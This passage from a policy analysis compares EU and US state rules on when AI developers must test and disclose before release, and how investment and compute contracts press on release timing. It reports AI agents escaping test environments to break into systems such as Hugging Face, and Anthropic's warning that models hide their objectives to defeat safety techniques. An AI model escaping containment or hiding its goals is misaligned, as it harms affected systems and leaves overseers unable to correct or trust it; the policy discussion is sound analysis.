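| Approved safety framework | EU code | Day −14 or earlier | AI Office, within 5 business days |
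| Full risk assessment | EU code | Day 0 | The company's decision-makers |
| Model report | EU code | Day 0, or about day 21 if the AI Office accepts a delay | AI Office |
| Transparency report | California | Day 0 | The public |
| Transparency report | New York, from 2027 | Day 0 | The public |
| Transparency report | Illinois, from 2027 | Day 0 | The public |
| Independent audit | Illinois, from 2028 | No date tied to release; up to about a year after | The auditor |

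### Which rules require a good result

Only the EU code contains an explicit duty to delay release. Companies that sign it may release a model only after determining that its risks are acceptable. Otherwise, they must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, as necessary.

The company writes the criteria for acceptable risk and judges whether the model meets them. It can release the model without the AI Office's agreement, and the office may not see the company's full reasoning until release day. If the office disagrees, it has to act against a model that people are already using. Its powers then range from testing the model to removing it from the market.

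| | Publish or report by release | Test before release | Wait for a good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Act and code | Yes, to the AI Office | Yes | Yes, but the company judges the result |
| California | Yes, to the public | If the company's framework promises it | If the company's framework promises it |
| New York | Yes, to the public | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois | Yes, to the public | As in California, with a yearly audit | As in California |

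Two state legislatures have voted to go further and ban the release of models that pose too great a risk. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, which would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature included a similar ban in the first version of RAISE, which it passed in June 2025, but the final version omits it. CSIS concludes that the strictest state proposals have failed, while those close to what companies already do have become law.

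The state laws can still make a company wait if it has promised to in its own framework. That gives legal force to pledges like Anthropic's and xAI's, unless the company makes them vaguer first.

The maximum fines also differ greatly. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, or $600 million for a company with $20 billion in sales. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

### One release under all four laws

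Suppose a large American developer has signed the EU code and plans to release a model worldwide on 1 March 2028. On 2 August 2027, it learns that the model will cross the EU's computing threshold. It must notify the Commission by 16 August, 198 days before the release, and approve its framework by 13 September.

On 21 February 2028, the company's tests show that the model gives novices real help with a biological weapon. The company's engineers need until 15 March to finish a filter that blocks requests for such help.

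In the EU, the company must wait for the filter unless it can argue that the risk is acceptable without it. In the three states, the company can release the model on 1 March if its framework allows this and it publishes a summary of the result the same day. If the company promised in its framework to wait for the filter, California could fine it for releasing the model early.

The company could therefore launch in America on 1 March and in Europe two weeks later. If it instead waited the two weeks everywhere, the EU code would protect Americans too.

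Now suppose it waits everywhere and releases the model on 15 March with the filter. The California, New York and Illinois reports are due that day. The EU report is due too, though the AI Office may accept the full version by 5 April. On 22 March, an outside tester finds an easy way around the filter.

This finding is late under all four laws. Under the EU code, the company must update its report within a reasonable time and restrict or withdraw the model if necessary. None of the state laws appears to require a new transparency report unless the company substantially modifies the model. In Illinois, an auditor who finishes on 31 December might discuss the problem 291 days after the release.

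If someone then used the model to break into a hospital's network, the company would have five days to send the AI Office a first report. California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but its definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, so a break-in that injured nobody might not count. New York's 72-hour deadline would also apply only if the incident met that state's definition.

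### California's first year

Checking whether a company had a transparency report online on release day is much easier than checking whether it ran the tests properly. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. The state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

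*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more favourable to SB 53. It describes the law as a way to generate evidence, in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. It calls the law a critical first step but in effect agrees with ARI that the checking is still weak, saying that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

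The purpose of the Carnegie study is to guide the state's choices, such as how detailed frameworks should be, so it is a poor substitute for a count of late or missing reports. Some of its contributors also have ties to the organisations involved. One has since joined the state office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the study's advisory group has joined OpenAI.

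OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro without its own system card. If Pro was only the Thinking model run several times, it may not have been a "new or substantially modified" model under California's law, and OpenAI may not have owed a separate report. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex in February was about whether OpenAI had followed its framework, which the law had made binding a month earlier. No fine for either release appears to be public.

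California's Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing yearly summaries of critical safety incidents by 1 January 2027. These should provide more evidence, but they will be anonymized, so readers may be unable to match an incident to a model and check whether the model's transparency report had mentioned the danger.

### Enforcement in Europe since August 2026

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers. Developers of the most powerful models received extra questions about their safety duties. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, puts the number of companies at more than 30.

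The Commission also wanted to know more about the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews article. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices.

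On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Neither company has been found to have broken the Act.

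An investigation might also show whether OpenAI had a warning before the Hugging Face breach. Huxiu, citing outside security experts, writes that an OpenAI team noticed unusual communications during testing in May but let training continue. If so, OpenAI overrode a finding from its own testing. Because Huxiu's sources are outside the company, the account needs confirmation from OpenAI's records.

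The first months of enforcement have focused on companies' conduct rather than on whether their model reports arrived on time. Most model reports are confidential, so outsiders can't count the late ones. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check test results itself.

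### Whether the Act covers testing

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a strong legal defence, because both sets of break-ins happened during tests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that another article also excludes such models from the Act's scope.

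Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Scannell added that its drafters had never envisaged agents escaping from tests and that it was a stretch to say an escaping agent had been put into service.

A Commission official, speaking anonymously, agreed that the AI Office won't enforce the Act during testing but argued that it can act once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The break-in at Hugging Face affected customers in the EU, and the Commission compares the break-in to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

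Parts of the rules support the Commission's reading. Companies have to notify it as soon as they know a model will cross the computing threshold, which can be long before release, so at least one duty starts during development. Under the code, companies also promise to assess risks throughout a model's life and to continue developing it only if those risks are acceptable. But the code is a way of complying with the Act, so it can't easily extend the Act to models outside its scope. Scannell's reading fits the wording better, even though the Commission's would serve the purpose of preventing harm.

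Even if the Commission wins, the Act would apply only after a model had escaped and done something that affected the EU, according to the official. Companies would have a reason to isolate their test systems better, but they would not have to show that the isolation works before starting a test.

Illinois's law may apply to this stage more directly. Huxiu notes that it explicitly covers development as well as deployment, although the main duty to disclose still starts at deployment.

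### The cost of waiting in Europe

Rules that make companies wait can also leave people without useful models. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examines 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

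That makes about 41 releases in the EU and 26 in the UK. GovAI counts 68 cases in all, so it seems to count a model twice if it was held back from both places. Using public sources, it tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases (82%) mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

Most of the regulatory cases were about data protection, especially training on personal data. The EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection laws. GovAI thinks the EU saw more delays because its regulators enforced theirs more aggressively and took longer to explain how they apply to language models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release, but the relevant part of the Act applied for only the last ten months of the period, and the Commission couldn't yet enforce it.

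GovAI found no model publicly released in the first five months of 2026 that reached the EU or the UK late. Some models went only to selected organisations, and US export controls later cut off access to Claude Fable 5 in Europe as well. GovAI suggests that American security concerns may now limit Europeans' access more than European regulation does.

The 11% combines short delays with models that never arrived, and gives a minor model the same weight as the best one available. Companies may also have blamed regulators for delays that had other causes. Because GovAI compares Europe with the United States, its data would miss a launch that a company delayed everywhere to satisfy the EU. The figures therefore can't show how long the AI Act's safety rules delayed releases, or whether anyone used a delay to run more tests.

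The web version of Claude 3 Opus reached the EU 71 days late, while it was the highest-performing model, although developers there could build on it from the start. If a model is useful for a year before a better one replaces it, a 71-day delay loses about 19% of its value, or 1.9 of the 10 points in the worked example at the start. That delay is worth it for an online model with a 5% chance of being dangerous, where the break-even loss is 3.2 points, but not for one with a 1% chance, where the break-even loss is only 0.6. A three-week delay would lose about 0.6 points, so it would be roughly worth it even at 1%.

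These comparisons assume that the company uses the delay to run a perfect test and that nobody can use the model in the meantime. If the company delays the release only in Europe, the second assumption is false. Europeans go without the benefits of the model, while a hacker in another country can already use it against them.

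## Investment and computing contracts signed before the results

An AI company and its investors have usually committed most of the money before the company has a safety report to publish. AI companies reserve computing power years ahead, often before they have trained the model that will run on it.

### What the payments depended on

In March 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. The first $10 billion was due within weeks and the other $30 billion at the end of the year. The total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure its for-profit business by 31 December. OpenAI finished restructuring on 28 October, and SoftBank completed the investment in December.

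In September 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. It would pay in steps as OpenAI put at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia's systems into use, or about $10 billion per gigawatt. The letter wasn't binding, and in February 2026 Nvidia put $30 billion into an OpenAI funding round instead.

Some of Anthropic's investors also sell it computing power. In November 2025 Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud service, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. By October 2026 Anthropic had agreements worth about $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026).

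No payment in these deals is publicly known to depend on a safety evaluation. The companies' announcements include no such condition, and press coverage of Anthropic's share-offering documents mentions none. The full contracts are mostly confidential, so one could contain such a clause.

The SoftBank deal shows that an investor can make a very large payment depend on something other than sales or profit. OpenAI stood to lose $20 billion if it missed the deadline, and it met the deadline two months early. If the same sum depended on a safety test, a company would have a strong reason to run the test on time, but also to choose an easy one.

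### Why companies sign early

Computing power is cheaper for a company that commits to it early. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of short-term computing power, which it said cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts, and a $2 billion charge for matching donations.

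A company that signs a short contract pays extra to be able to decide later. Suppose it can rent computers for five years at $10 billion a year, or for one year at $14 billion and then sign for the other four at $10 billion a year. Starting with the short contract costs $4 billion more if the company stays, and saves $36 billion if it leaves after the first year because of a bad result. The short contract is cheaper on average if the chance of leaving is above 10%.

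A company will seldom want to leave a computing contract because one model tested badly, since it can use the same computers to fix the model, train another or serve its existing customers. The case for delaying the contract until a particular model has passed its tests is therefore weak, but there is a danger that the contract will make it harder to delay the model's release.

### What Anthropic told investors

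Before a US company first sells shares to the public, it must file a Form S-1 describing its business and the risks of investing in it. Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft on 1 June and made its filing public on 26 October.

The first page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company must balance investors' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its public purpose, the responsible development of AI. This gives the board legal room to delay a profitable model. Outside shareholders would also find it hard to force the board to release one, because the founders' shares carry 50.1% of the general vote and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the directors.

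The same arrangement makes it hard for outside shareholders to insist on a safety test, so investors who want one have to make it a condition before they buy.

Anthropic's SEC filing includes about 90 pages on risks. In it, the company says its safeguards against misuse are incomplete and that people have already got around them (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). It also warns that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures (Mills, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, 2026). Anthropic is therefore telling investors that it may have a model to sell before it has adequate tests or safeguards for it.

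Anthropic says its ability to measure how well its models are aligned may decline because they have got better at defeating some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, also quotes its warning that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Insurers often require safety checks before covering a factory or a ship, but they can't require them for a risk they won't insure.

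In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the company still plays down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety because it wants to sound like a normal business.

### A threshold met eight days before the sale

While it was preparing the sale, Anthropic changed what it told investors about its threshold for AI-accelerated research.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | First public filing: Anthropic may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
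| 2 November | First amendment: this has already happened in the past, and the company "may imminently meet" its threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its estimate of the acceleration |
| 9 November | Date on the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which says that this model doesn't seem to meet the threshold |
| 10 November | Second amendment: Anthropic has met the threshold |
| 18 November | Anthropic sets the share price |

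A single model would also meet the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, but Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to that. Anthropic based its decision on the company's overall pace instead, so the system card and the amendment don't contradict each other.

Zinner points out that a rule based on expectations makes sense because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for the benchmark makes its safety decision too late. But readers of the filing can't check Anthropic's forecast, because the company did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Anthropic also removed a sentence saying that none of its current models exceeded the threshold.

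Buyers of the shares had this information eight days before the price was set, so it was not late for them, but they had no account of what would follow. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. Its policy includes plans for closer monitoring of AI development inside the company, more security research and regular reports, none of which would necessarily delay a product. The policy also includes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

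The news did not put buyers off. The same amendment proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reported that the shares sold at $83, about 12% above the middle of that range, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Many investors may have read the announcement as good news, since a company that improves its models twice as fast should have better products to sell.

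The announcement came after the computing contracts. By 2 November Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The figure for Google alone had grown by $6.8 billion in the week since the first filing. An earlier announcement might not have reduced these sums, because a company whose AI speeds up its research has more use for computers.

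### How payments can press on a release

Money already spent is no reason to release a model, since the company can't get it back either way. The same is true of a fixed payment due next year, unless the company needs income from the new model to make it.

Suppose a three-month delay for testing would cost a company $5 billion in lost income. If it has plenty of cash, that is the whole cost. If it has little, it may also miss a payment for its computers and lose, say, another $30 billion when its lenders and suppliers react. With a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, the first company should wait if the delay would prevent at least $100 billion of harm in the dangerous case (5 ÷ 0.05), and the second should wait if it would prevent at least $700 billion (35 ÷ 0.05). The company that is short of cash therefore has a much stronger reason to release an equally dangerous model without waiting.

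According to Anthropic's filings, some of its agreements require minimum payments whatever the demand, while customers can cut their use of Claude fairly quickly. About 83% of the company's 2025 revenue came from usage-based charges, according to Huxiu. Mills also reports a warning that failing to meet certain obligations could put Anthropic in default on others, bring forward the repayment of its debts and endanger its access to computers.

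The filings also describe pressure from competitors. Anthropic says its success largely depends on having the best models. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it tells investors that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. If so, Anthropic's business needs the same acceleration that its safety policy treats as a warning sign.

No public document shows Anthropic releasing a model early, or cutting a test short, because a payment was due, so any effect of these contracts on release decisions is an inference. Anthropic's finances also suggest the pressure is still moderate. Rijo describes the $895.4 billion as spread over about two decades, an average of roughly $45 billion a year. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion before the share sale, enough for almost three years at that rate without any revenue. The actual payments are probably uneven,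 though, and Mowshowitz expects the company to need more computing power.

Later in November, after it had sold the shares, Anthropic also announced its delay of at least six weeks. The delay is evidence that a company with huge commitments can still wait. But Anthropic had just raised $81.3 billion, so the delay is weak evidence of what it would do if it were short of money.

### An investor who asked for a pause

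In October Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, urged Anthropic to pause its share offering until it had resolved concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. Levine, who oversees pension funds with about $330 billion, argued that a catastrophic accident after the listing could badly damage the share price, according to 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026).

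Levine had little leverage. The city's existing stake in Anthropic was worth less than $10 million, 华尔街见闻's *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO* reported, and the company went on to raise more than 8,000 times that amount. Google and Nvidia, larger investors that also supply Anthropic, were among the buyers in a separate $26 billion share sale, according to 第一财经's *壹评级：Anthropic更新招股书，上市表现将影响全球AI算力链风偏* (2026). A supplier earns money when Anthropic uses more computers, so it may be less willing than a pension fund to support a condition that could slow the company down.

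Levine's request, as reported, also did not specify a test, tester or pass mark. The day before the letter became public, Anthropic announced that METR would get the same access as its employees. The company could present this as an answer, and nobody could show that it fell short of the request.

### Research funders that pay after a test

Public research agencies often release money in phases. DARPA, the US military's research agency, does this in its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, which aims to find out whether any company can build, by 2033, a quantum computer whose results are worth more than it costs.

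| Stage | What the company must provide | Most DARPA will pay |
|---|---|---|
| A, six months | A plausible design for such a computer | $1 million |
| B, one year | A detailed plan for building it, including the main risks | $15 million |
| C | Hardware and evidence for an independent team to check | $300 million |

By November 2025, eleven companies had advanced to Stage B. When DARPA decides whether to admit one of them to Stage C, it will have committed to that company at most $16 million of a possible $316 million, or about 5%.

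Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) planned a simpler version for the machine-learning part of its Safeguarded AI programme. Several teams would get small grants to write detailed proposals, and ARIA would then give one team £18 million based on its judgement of the proposal, not on a test.

Private investors could copy DARPA's small first payments and its use of independent experts. They already pay in installments, as SoftBank did, and some have agreed to let outsiders judge technical questions. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel must verify any claim by OpenAI to have built artificial general intelligence, because parts of their deal depended on whether it had.

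An investor could hold back part of a payment until outside testers had spent 20 working days with the company's next major model and reported to the company's board. Requiring a finished test would be safer than requiring a good result, because the company would have less to gain from an easy test. But this requirement wouldn't stop the company from releasing a dangerous model.

Investors could reasonably object to making payments conditional on safety tests. DARPA benefits from learning that a design won't work, but an investor wants a return and may lose it if a payment arrives late and a rival gets ahead. Data center builders also need money for land, power and chips long before there is a model to test. And since safety tests often give ambiguous results, the investor and the company could end up in court over whether the condition had been met.

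Competition between investors is probably the biggest obstacle to safety conditions on investment. A small quantum company has few other places to get $300 million, but Anthropic sold its shares above the proposed range without accepting any known safety condition, and could have turned away a single investor who insisted on one. Such a condition would be more realistic if several of the largest investors demanded it together, or if a stock exchange required it of every AI company that wanted to list.

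Investors do have a financial reason to care about AI safety. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an interviewee named Rolfes treats it as an operational risk that grows as AI agents get more freedom to act. The possible consequences Rolfes lists include lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs, lost trust and slower deployments. An investor who sees slower deployment as a harm may want to know about a bad test result and still hope that it doesn't delay the product.
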